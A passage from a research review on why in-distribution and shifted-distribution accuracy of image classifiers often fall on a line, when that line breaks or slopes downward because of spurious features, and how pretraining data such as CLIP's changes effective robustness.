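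Another difficulty is that neural networks apply a linear classifier to the features their earlier layers compute, not to pixels, so the condition should hold for those features. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested this, again with CIFAR-10 models and Gaussian noise. They compared the class means and covariances of the ID and OOD features by cosine similarity, which is 1 if only the scale has changed. For ordinary networks, the similarity averaged 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances.

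They then applied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled images from the shifted test set. A simple form, which only recomputes the statistics that the network uses to normalize its internal activations, raised the two similarities to 0.99 and 0.97. Another adaptation method restored the line, raising R² for accuracy from 0.39 to 1.0. Kim and colleagues also estimated α and γ from the features. For the simple method, these estimates predicted a slope of 0.751, and the observed slope was 0.758.

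The close match in slope is the best evidence that the Gaussian account applies to deep networks. However, the match comes from networks that have already seen OOD images, so it doesn't show that the same condition produces the line for ordinary networks on a natural shift. The predicted slope also varied between architectures, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. If each network has its own features and its own slope, the theorem doesn't explain why different networks share a line.

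### Better models rarely fail where worse ones succeed

A second explanation makes no assumption about the shape of the data and looks at which images the models get right. It comes from Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*

Suppose three models classify 60%, 70% and 80% of ID images correctly, and each better model gets everything right that the worse ones do. The second model's lead over the first comes from one kind of image, and the third model's lead over the second comes from another. If the shift changes how common both kinds are by the same factor, the two leads stay in proportion and the three models remain on a line.

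The argument requires that the shift not change the frequencies of the two sets very differently and that the models be similar. Neither condition is enough alone. If images of the first kind grew to 40% of the new test set and the second kind disappeared, the OOD accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. To show that the models must also be similar, Mania and Sra constructed three models with independent errors and a shift no larger, by their measure, than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The middle model was 16.3 points off the line. If the models were in perfect order, a shift of that size could put it at most 5.5 points off.

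When two real models are compared, the more accurate one usually gets right the images that the less accurate one gets right. Among 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model of a pair was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made their errors independently, this would happen on 14% of images.

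These measurements explain why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie so close to it. For models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy and a 5% share of such images, the worst case is still 4.2 points from the best-fitting line, while the real models are all within about one point of the probit line. The guarantee is even weaker on CIFAR-10.1, where some rare combinations of right and wrong answers become more than twice as common, yet the observed fit there is among the tightest.

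Mania and Sra also see less significance in the probit scale than Recht and colleagues did, and suggest that its good fit may be a fortunate accident. Two straight line segments on raw accuracy axes fit the ImageNetV2 results about as well as one line on probit axes (R² of 0.997 and 0.998).

The larger gap is that nobody knows why the models are so similar. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else, but don't settle it. The answer matters for training robust models, because if the similarity comes from the training images, changing the architecture or optimizer probably won't remove it.

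### Lines from random features

A third group of results concerns models simple enough to analyse exactly but closer to neural networks than a plain linear classifier. A random-features model passes its input through a layer of random, fixed weights and trains only the final layer. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, let the number of inputs, features and training examples all grow large together. They proved that, as the number of features varies,

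shifted error = E₀ + slope × unshifted error,

where neither E₀ nor the slope depends on the number of features. The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Roughly, a shift is hard if it puts more weight on directions that varied little in the training data, which the model has learned poorly. ImageNet models show the same pattern: the slope is above 1 on greyscale-corrupted images and below 1 on images that most annotators agreed about.

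The line here is exact, but it relates squared errors in a regression task rather than the probit accuracies in classification that the testbeds compare. It requires more features than training examples and no ridge penalty. A small penalty bends the line only slightly, but with fewer features than examples the relationship curves sharply.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved that larger models lose less accuracy under shifts that meet certain conditions, and they describe this as greater robustness. In this report's terms, the larger models move along the line but have no effective robustness.

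LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, extended this kind of result to classification and to many more training choices. They considered linear models with a ridge penalty and almost any convex loss. In high dimensions, the trained weights then always amount to the true weights multiplied by *a*, plus random noise multiplied by *c*. Scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change a classifier's answers, so its accuracy depends only on the ratio of *c* to *a*. Changing the loss, the ridge strength, the label noise or the number of examples affects accuracy only through that ratio, so accuracy on the original and shifted data moves along a fixed curve.

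If the shifted data contain no directions that were missing from the training data, the curve is

log tan(πR′) = log tan(πR) + ½ log h,

where R and R′ are the ID and OOD error rates and h measures how much harder the shift makes the task. With h = 5, for example, an ID error of 10% becomes 20%, and one of 5% becomes about 10.8%. The log-tangent scale resembles the probit scale, so this is close to the line that real classifiers follow.

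The result has limits that bear on training choices. Replacing the ridge penalty with an L1 penalty can break the relationship if the shift emphasizes features that the model learned badly. Each curve also applies only to a particular set of features. LeJeune and colleagues trained several deep networks to tell odd from even digits on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, and tested them on a harder set called ARDIS. The networks followed different curves during training, and the theory fit most of them well, but not the ResNet-50.

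### What the explanations imply for training choices

The three explanations differ on how a model could leave the line. Under the Gaussian model with a simple change of scale, nothing learned from ID data can leave it, but if the covariance changes shape, the right regularization can move a model off it. According to Mania and Sra, a new method would have to change which images a model gets right, not just how many, unless it exposes a larger shift than earlier models did. In LeJeune and colleagues' theory, changing the loss or the amount of data does not move a model off the line, but changing the features might.

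The testbed results don't fit that last theory well. Networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers use very different features, or no learned features at all, yet they share a line on CIFAR-10.2. On other shifts, features do seem to matter. DINO and MoCo, the two self-supervised ResNet-50s, agree on ImageNetV2 but not on sketches. One plausible explanation is that rebuilt test sets mostly make the task harder for every kind of feature, while a change from photographs to drawings favours some features over others. No one has shown this directly, and the Gaussian model only partly helps to identify which real shifts are of which type. Spurious features, which predict the label only in the training data, could also keep models from sharing a line.

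No theory has closed this gap since. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, lists a predictive theory of OOD generalization among them. Its version of the problem has been solved for linear systems but remains open for neural networks of finite width, even when a layer has only two units.

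## When does the line break or slope downward?

Spurious features can break the line or make it slope downward. If networks with equal ID accuracy rely on them to different degrees, their OOD accuracy scatters. If relying on them more raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, the line slopes downward. Average accuracy on a test set may still rise along a clean line when models with higher ID accuracy do worse on some of its images, because they can do much better on the others.

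### Equal ID accuracy, unequal OOD accuracy

The clearest case of scatter is Camelyon17, in which a model decides whether a patch of tissue contains tumour. The OOD patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stains and images its tissue differently. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and random features models on this task with many random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to about 95%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line to at least 150 networks from the same testbed and reported an R² of 0.26, compared with 0.998 on the satellite images of FMoW.

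The seed accounts for some of this. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 finding by D'Amour and colleagues that changing only the seed produces a wide variety of accuracies on Camelyon17. This is called underspecification. Several features of a tissue patch may predict tumour equally well in the training hospitals, and ordinary training does not favour the ones that will still work elsewhere, so which ones a network uses can depend on chance. Language models have the same problem. Teney and colleagues also cite McCoy and colleagues, who trained copies of the language model BERT with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on the standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but very differently on HANS, a harder test for the same task.

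Chance differences between runs can't be the whole explanation, though. Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten independent runs, which should reduce random variation to about a third, yet OOD accuracy still varied a great deal. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) substantially reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

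The test set may add to the scatter. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a network that misclassifies one will probably misclassify many. A large test set of similar patches can therefore give as imprecise an estimate of accuracy as a much smaller set of unrelated patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with many altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the OOD variation much more than doing it to the training set.

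### How a shortcut reverses the slope

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced ColoredMNIST, a data set built to make a shortcut fail. MNIST's handwritten digits 0 to 4 get one label and 5 to 9 the other. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so even perfect recognition of the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit then gets one of two colours, which agrees with the label on 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but on only 10% in the test domain.

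A classifier that uses only shape scores 75% everywhere. One that uses only colour averages 85% on the training domains and 10% on the test domain. Now let a classifier follow colour on a random share p of the images and shape on the rest:

- ID accuracy = 75 + 10p
- OOD accuracy = 75 − 65p

These classifiers lie exactly on a straight line, along which OOD accuracy falls 6.5 points for every point of ID accuracy gained. Ordinary training pushes a model toward the end with high ID and low OOD accuracy, because colour is the better predictor in the training data.

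*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows the same failure in trained models. The baseline algorithms did well in the domains where colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and poorly in the domain where the relationship was reversed. Adding a domain with 70% agreement left a large gap between the worst domain and the typical one. The gap was much smaller after adding a domain where colour usually disagreed with the label.

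The design needs the flipped labels because, with clean labels, shape would predict every label correctly and colour would add nothing. Label noise is also central to *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2024), which studies it in combination with nuisance features, inputs that carry no information about the label. To fit mislabelled training examples exactly, a model must distinguish them from correctly labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so.

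An invented example shows how this could produce a downward slope. Suppose a classifier trained on little data has learned a weak signal and ignores the nuisance features. Its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%, both before and after the shift. A second classifier, trained on more data, has learned a signal 1.5 times as strong, but it has also memorized some mislabelled examples by giving a nuisance feature a weight of 0.1. If that feature has a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary data, it barely lowers ID accuracy, which is 93%, 9 points higher than the first classifier's. If the shift raises the standard deviation to 15, OOD accuracy is Φ(1.5/√3.25), or 80%, which is 4 points lower than the first classifier's.

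Teney and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, a spurious feature can raise OOD error even when its correlation with the target has the same sign in ID and OOD data. In their model, the target y depends on invariant features in the same way in both, while each spurious feature equals y plus noise whose size differs between them. If the noise changes enough, adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error.

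In the simplest case, y = x + ε and the spurious feature is s = y + αη, where x, ε and η are independent and each has variance 1. Using x alone gives a mean squared error of 1 both before and after the shift. If α² = 1 in the training data, the best predictor is the average of x and s, and its ID error is 0.5. If the shift changes α², the same predictor's error becomes (1 + α²)/4, which exceeds 1 when α² exceeds 3 and reaches 2.5 at α² = 9. At these values s is still positively correlated with y, but the predictor gives it too much weight.

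### Downward slopes in real data sets

Constructed examples can't show whether in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy trade off in practice. In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on many data sets and found several patterns, including vertical and horizontal bands of models, but no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues suspected that the choice of models had hidden it, so they returned to Camelyon17 to check.

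They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their training seed and retrained just the final linear layer of each. Using ten new seeds and ten training lengths, from 1 to 10 epochs, for each network produced 1,000 classifiers. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalizes them for being sensitive to the same features. This produced up to 24,000 more classifiers, covering a wider range of accuracies.

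In separate plots for each original network, longer retraining tended to bring slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. This pattern appeared for nearly all ten networks, though it was sometimes hard to see because ID accuracy varied so little. It was much clearer among the deliberately diverse classifiers. For some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the classifier with the highest OOD accuracy was not the one with the highest ID accuracy.

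The trade-off disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for 10 epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. Any study that trains every model for a fixed time, or keeps only the version with the best ID accuracy, could miss a downward slope in the same way.

They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further data sets, this time using standard architectures and well-known training methods without the diversity penalty. They trained each method with 10 seeds and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. Two clear cases were Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and WildTime-arXiv, where the data shift over time. For each run, they highlighted the epochs with the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy. These points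 are weak evidence by themselves, because choosing them this way would give the first the higher ID accuracy and the second the higher OOD accuracy even if the two accuracies fluctuated independently. The trends across whole runs and across methods are better evidence.

Most of the Camelyon17 evidence comes from linear classifiers on frozen features, and Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common downward slopes are. Even where the slope is downward, a different method can improve both ID and OOD accuracy. The best published methods for Camelyon17 add knowledge about the task and beat all of these classifiers on both.

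### Do benchmarks with a line test for shortcuts?

Spurious features can reverse the slope, yet the line still slopes upward on many benchmarks. One possible explanation is that harmful shortcuts are rare. Another, which *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues for, is that the benchmarks don't contain them.

Domain generalization is the field that tries to train models for data from unfamiliar sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested the field's methods on seven data sets and found that carefully implemented ERM, the ordinary way to train a model, matched the state of the art on all of them. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still saw no clear evidence that the specialized methods were better on standard benchmarks. These results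 are puzzling because many of the specialized methods aim to stop models from relying on unstable features, which should give them an advantage over ERM, since ERM uses whatever predicts the label.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition. After the shift, the spurious association must either reverse or become sufficiently noisy. It reverses in ColoredMNIST and becomes noisy enough in the regression above when α² exceeds 3. When the conditions hold, models that exploit the spurious feature gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, so the rising line disappears. A benchmark that shows the line therefore doesn't meet the conditions, and Salaudeen and colleagues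 call it misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious features. Most of the leading data sets they examined still show the line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest tube, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. If the test X-rays come from another hospital that also images patients after treatment, the cue still works, and a model that relies on it more will score higher on both the original test and the new one. The model would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend favouring benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line. They also recommend against averaging results across data sets, because the average can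 hide the informative ones.

The argument is sound for its stated purpose, but a benchmark that is "misspecified" for that purpose can still suit another. Someone who wants to know how well a model will classify next year's satellite images has good reason to use FMoW, whether or not models that rely on shortcuts do worse under its shift. The absence of a line is also poor evidence that a benchmark tests for spurious features, because a small or repetitive test set can break the line, and so can a change in the covariance of the data, as with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

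Shortcuts can lower OOD accuracy even when the models fall on a line. Suppose every network in a testbed relies on image backgrounds to the same degree, and the networks differ only in how well they recognise the objects. Their ID and OOD accuracy will rise together, even if relying on backgrounds lowers every network's OOD accuracy by several points.

The argument does affect how to read negative results about training methods. If a method teaches a model to ignore a shortcut, the benefit won't appear on a test set where the shortcut still works. A method that fails to beat the line on ImageNetV2 doesn't help with that shift, but it might still help with a shift like the one in ColoredMNIST.

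### Downward slopes hidden in an average

A benchmark might contain harmful shortcuts and still show a rising line if they affect only some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. It works as follows:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the ID data, between 710 and 4,200 per data set.
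2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Fix a number S, and look for the S examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy across models, on probit axes.
4. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples again, using models that played no part in choosing them.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so in the third step the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their total close to S. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

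The table gives the Pearson correlation R. For the subsets, it also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

| OOD test set | R, all examples | Largest subset found | R, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
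| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from another data set) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (animals at a new camera location) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the X-ray subset covers more than half of its test set. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results. But the rank correlation is positive on the hospital 5 and PACS subsets, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative R on those subsets. Outliers may also explain why correlations are so high on the full Camelyon17 test sets, even though Miller and colleagues found no line for that dataset. The rank correlations on the full sets are lower, at 0.81 for hospital 4 and 0.48 for hospital 5.

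The fourth step matters because choosing examples for their negative correlation can produce one by chance. Even if the models' errors were random, the better models would happen to miss some examples, and the algorithm would collect them. That correlation wouldn't carry over to new models. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the result, and the negative correlations held up in the last group.

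Random splits can put very similar models on both sides, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152. The researchers therefore repeated the test with each architecture family kept on one side, so ResNets, for example, were used to choose the examples or to test them, but not both. The correlations changed in strength but not in direction. They show the X-ray data as an example, which already had the strongest effect.

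The paper also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets nearly always kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, though on the X-rays they fell as low as −0.44. Picking the images least similar to the training data often gave positive correlations. The subsets of different sizes that OODSelect chose overlapped more than chance would predict, even though it chose each one separately.

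These controls make it very unlikely that the effect is only statistical noise, but they don't show that a spurious feature causes it. Mislabelled examples would behave in much the same way, because on a two-class task a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which is marked wrong if the label is wrong. The same would happen with new models and architectures. Tests of vision-language models that weren't trained on the task provide some evidence against this explanation. Their accuracy on the selected examples rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00, whereas wrong labels should have made the better models do worse. However, the comparison is imperfect, because the ID images are also unfamiliar to these models, or else the models may have seen both sets in training.

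The sizes of the subsets are also easy to misread, because OODSelect controls the number of examples and the correlation but not how much accuracy falls. Suppose better models lose 10 points on 5,000 X-rays and do the same as worse models on another 50,000. Accuracy on all 55,000 then falls by less than one point, yet the correlation can be close to −1. So a subset with 77% of the images is what remains after removing the 23% on which better models gain the most. Better models do worse on that subset on average, but not necessarily on every image in it.

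For most data sets, there is no information about what the selected images have in common, and an attempt to have AI models describe the differences gave inconsistent results. The X-ray data and Terra Incognita are exceptions. In the X-ray data, 68% of the selected images carry the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full test set, and the selection also differs in sex, race and how many patients have support devices. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions. In Terra Incognita, the selection includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded images tend to show centred animals in daylight. Nobody has yet collected new images that fit a description like these and checked whether the slope is still negative.

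In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues claimed that the rising line is often an artifact of aggregation. In the NeurIPS version, they claim only that it can be one, which fits the evidence better. The X-ray and comment results are good evidence that a clean line for average accuracy can hide a group of examples on which more accurate models do worse.

### When failed models create a line

The opposite mistake can also happen, when a line appears that the working models don't follow. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) came across this with census data in *Data Curation Matters*. They trained models to predict whether an American adult earned more than $50,000 in 2018, with training and test data from different places among five states and Puerto Rico. They trained the same models, with the same settings, on the original tables and on text embeddings. For the embeddings, they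 turned each row into a sentence and had a large language model convert it into a list of 4,096 numbers. They evaluated 4,615 configurations.

Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. Such a model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is correct. All models that collapse to the same answer therefore have the same ID and OOD accuracy, and they land on a single point in the plot. Mattioli and colleagues found that this can make the line appear to fit better than it does.

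An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 50 working models have ID accuracies around 80% and OOD accuracies around 75%, each with a standard deviation of one point and no correlation between them, so R² is about 0. Adding 50 collapsed models at 60% and 55% raises R² for the whole group to about 0.99, because the line only has to connect two clusters. The line still can't predict which of the working models will do best under the shift. Removing models that give a constant answer and rechecking the fit among usable models guards against this.

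### Checking for a line without labels

Finding out whether ID and OOD accuracy follow a line under a given shift normally requires labelled OOD data, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a check that needs only unlabelled images. They measured agreement, the share of images on which two neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong. When ID and OOD accuracy follow a tight line, ID and OOD agreement usually do too, with almost the same slope and intercept. When accuracy doesn't follow a tight line, agreement doesn't either, as on Camelyon17, where R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

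The agreement line can also predict OOD accuracy. On FMoW, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121 on probit axes. For a network with 60% ID accuracy, it gives an OOD accuracy of 54.8%, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%. Baek and colleagues built a prediction method on this idea, and its average error was 2 points or less across the shifts with a tight agreement line.

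The agreement line matches the accuracy line in slope and intercept only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models fall on the same accuracy line on the fog corruption of CIFAR-10, but their agreement follows different lines. The match can be imperfect even for neural networks. On CIFAR-10.2, the slope is 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy, a statistically significant difference. Using the agreement line to predict the OOD accuracy of a network with 95% ID accuracy would give 87.6% instead of 83.5%.

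No theorem guarantees the connection, so the check could fail on a new kind of shift. Two collapsed networks that always give the same answer agree on every image, however inaccurate they are. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting OOD performance, including one based on agreement. Most of them do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

Agreement also can't replace labels for measuring effective robustness (ρ). It can be used to estimate the baseline, but ρ also depends on the model's true OOD accuracy, which has to be measured on labelled data.

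### Measuring robustness without a line

Without a stable line, ρ no longer has a clear meaning. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to Camelyon17 predicts about 74.5% OOD accuracy for a network with 95% ID accuracy. If that network's actual OOD accuracy were 90%, its ρ would be about +15 points, and if it were 50%, about −25. A ρ of +15 would be extraordinary on ImageNetV2. On Camelyon17, ordinary training already produces models with OOD accuracies anywhere between 50% and 95%, so a ρ of +15 may be due to the random seed alone.

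When the line slopes downward, ρ may not reflect the improvement a researcher wants. If the ColoredMNIST classifiers above are the baseline, the one that uses only shape is exactly on their line, so its ρ is zero, even though it is 65 points more accurate under the shift than the one that uses only colour.

Comparing methods at matched accuracy doesn't require a linear trend, but it takes many training runs when OOD accuracy varies widely between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, measuring the difference between two methods to within 3 points takes about 85 runs of each (for a 95% confidence interval).

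Comparing two methods at a single ID accuracy isn't enough if the slope might be negative. On ColoredMNIST, for example, no shape-only classifier can reach 85% ID accuracy, so a comparison at that level would leave out the model that does best under the shift. Researchers therefore need to compare the methods at every ID accuracy both can reach, including checkpoints from early in training, and report separately how each performs outside that range.

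## Is pretraining data what moves models off the line?

Pretraining data can move models off the line, and there is more evidence for this than for any other change to training. But extra data often doesn't, and some of the largest gains come when the pretraining data contain images like those in the shifted test set.

### Extra data for ImageNet models

The testbed of Taori and colleagues includes 30 models that learned from much more than the standard ImageNet training set. Among the more accurate models, these were the main ones above the ImageNetV2 line, but not by much:

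| Model | Training data beyond standard ImageNet | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt networks | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from JFT, a Google-internal collection | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

The line predicts that NoisyStudent will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and it loses 7.5. That is weak evidence by itself, because BN-Inception beats its own prediction by about as much (ρ = +1.0) with no extra data. The amount of data can't explain why NoisyStudent did better than the ResNet-101, since both used JFT. Self-training, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier model produced, may have helped NoisyStudent.

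Gains are much larger on some other shifts. On ImageNet-R's renditions, models trained on extra data have a ρ of up to 29.1 points, though again some gain far less.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that training on fewer ImageNet images or classes leaves ρ unchanged. Taori and colleagues suggest that the subsets may have had no effect because they varied the amount of data but not its source. They also suggest that extra data may help only once a model's ID accuracy is nearly saturated, a level no model trained on part of ImageNet could reach. Later experiments favour the first explanation, because models with less than 40% ImageNet accuracy can be above the line if their training images come from outside ImageNet.

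### Pretraining before and after fine-tuning

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for other tasks. These networks had higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch. But both groups follow the same line on the CIFAR-10 rebuilds and the satellite images of FMoW, so pretraining raised accuracy without adding effective robustness there. The pretrained networks form a different line only on iWildCam's animal photographs.

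Miller and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from viewpoints. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, while the iWildCam training images come from a limited set of fixed cameras. A network that learned from ImageNet to ignore the angle may therefore do better on images from a new camera. FMoW's satellite images are all taken from directly above, so this ability would help little there. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

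How a pretrained model is used also matters. ImageNet models applied zero-shot to CIFAR-10 leave the usual line and form another one, closer to the diagonal. These models never trained on CIFAR-10, so their training should not bias them toward its test set over the rebuilt ones, but they still lose some accuracy on the rebuilds. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual drop occurs partly because ordinary training biases models toward CIFAR-10's own images, and partly because the rebuilt test sets are somewhat harder for current methods.

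Two zero-shot CLIP models were slightly above the usual line but below the line for zero-shot ImageNet models. Training just a linear classifier on CLIP's features moved the results back toward the usual line. Pretraining can evidently give a model some effective robustness that it loses when adapted to the task.

### Separating CLIP's data from its method

CLIP made pretraining data a central topic in this literature. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors of the same dimension. Training uses a contrastive loss, which increases the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption relative to other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a frog" for every class and picks the class whose phrase is most similar to the image.

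OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose only 6, and they are also well above the line on several other shifts. This comparison can't show why, because CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in many ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, language during training, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

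Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness by citing the subsampling results. To test the effect of language, they built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 ImageNet images with the titles, descriptions and tags that people gave them on Flickr. The text contains the name of the ImageNet class for 94% of these images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. Both followed roughly the same line on most shifts, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, even though that encoder had learned from all 400 million captions.

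The best model trained on the full captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below the accuracy of the models these experiments are meant to explain. Fang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on all of ImageNet, replacing the captions with sentences made from the class names. It reached 76.6% and behaved like an ordinary classifier. Those sentences contain no more information than labels do, so this result is better evidence about the contrastive loss than about language.

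A second experiment started from data on which CLIP training does give effective robustness, namely YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. Fang and colleagues tried to get the same result almost without language:

1. They took a network that had learned from the images alone with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture.
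2. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose caption matched exactly one class.
3. They fine-tuned the network on these images as an ordinary classifier, with no text encoder.

This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two have similar effective robustness, and both are above the line for ImageNet models.

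The prompts did not matter for robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different templates, class names and even random words, some prompts raised ρ, but they did so by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with those of a random classifier had the same effect. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) showed little or no effective robustness. Methods can still differ, as the gap of several points between MoCo and DINO on sketches shows.

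The remaining explanation is the source of the images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training distribution. But YFCC and ImageNet differ in what people photographed, how the images were selected and how often each class appears, so comparing them shows that some such difference matters, but not that diversity is the cause.

### More sources, diluted robustness

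If diverse data were enough for robustness, a model trained on a mixture of sources should be at least as robust as one trained on any single source. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* by training CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on six collections of captioned images.

| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
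| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | None |
| LAION (subset) | Web pages from Common Crawl | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock photographs and illustrations | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | None |

No pretraining source was best on every shift, and on ImageNetV2 the models from all six sources fell on the same line. A gain in effective robustness therefore depends on both the pretraining data and the test set, so calling a pretraining set "robust" means little unless the shift is named. The Wikipedia result shows that carefully edited data does not guarantee robustness.

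Nguyen and colleagues then mixed YFCC and LAION. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from each fell on a line between the lines for the two sources alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. When they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. ResNets trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to CLIP.

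For any one shift, then, adding data from a weaker source reduces the robustness that the best source gives. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect might still prefer a mixture, since it avoids the worst result on each shift. Averaging the outputs of two models trained on separate sources gave about the same line as training one model on both. Developers can therefore use averaging to estimate, with little compute, the effect of adding a source before training a model on the combined data.

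The results also qualify the idea that models need only more or cleaner data, because choosing which examples to keep can evidently improve robustness in ways that adding more does not. LAION was built by using an existing CLIP model to discard web images that didn't fit their captions, and later CLIP models trained on the filtered data were more robust to some shifts.

### What counts as in-distribution for CLIP?

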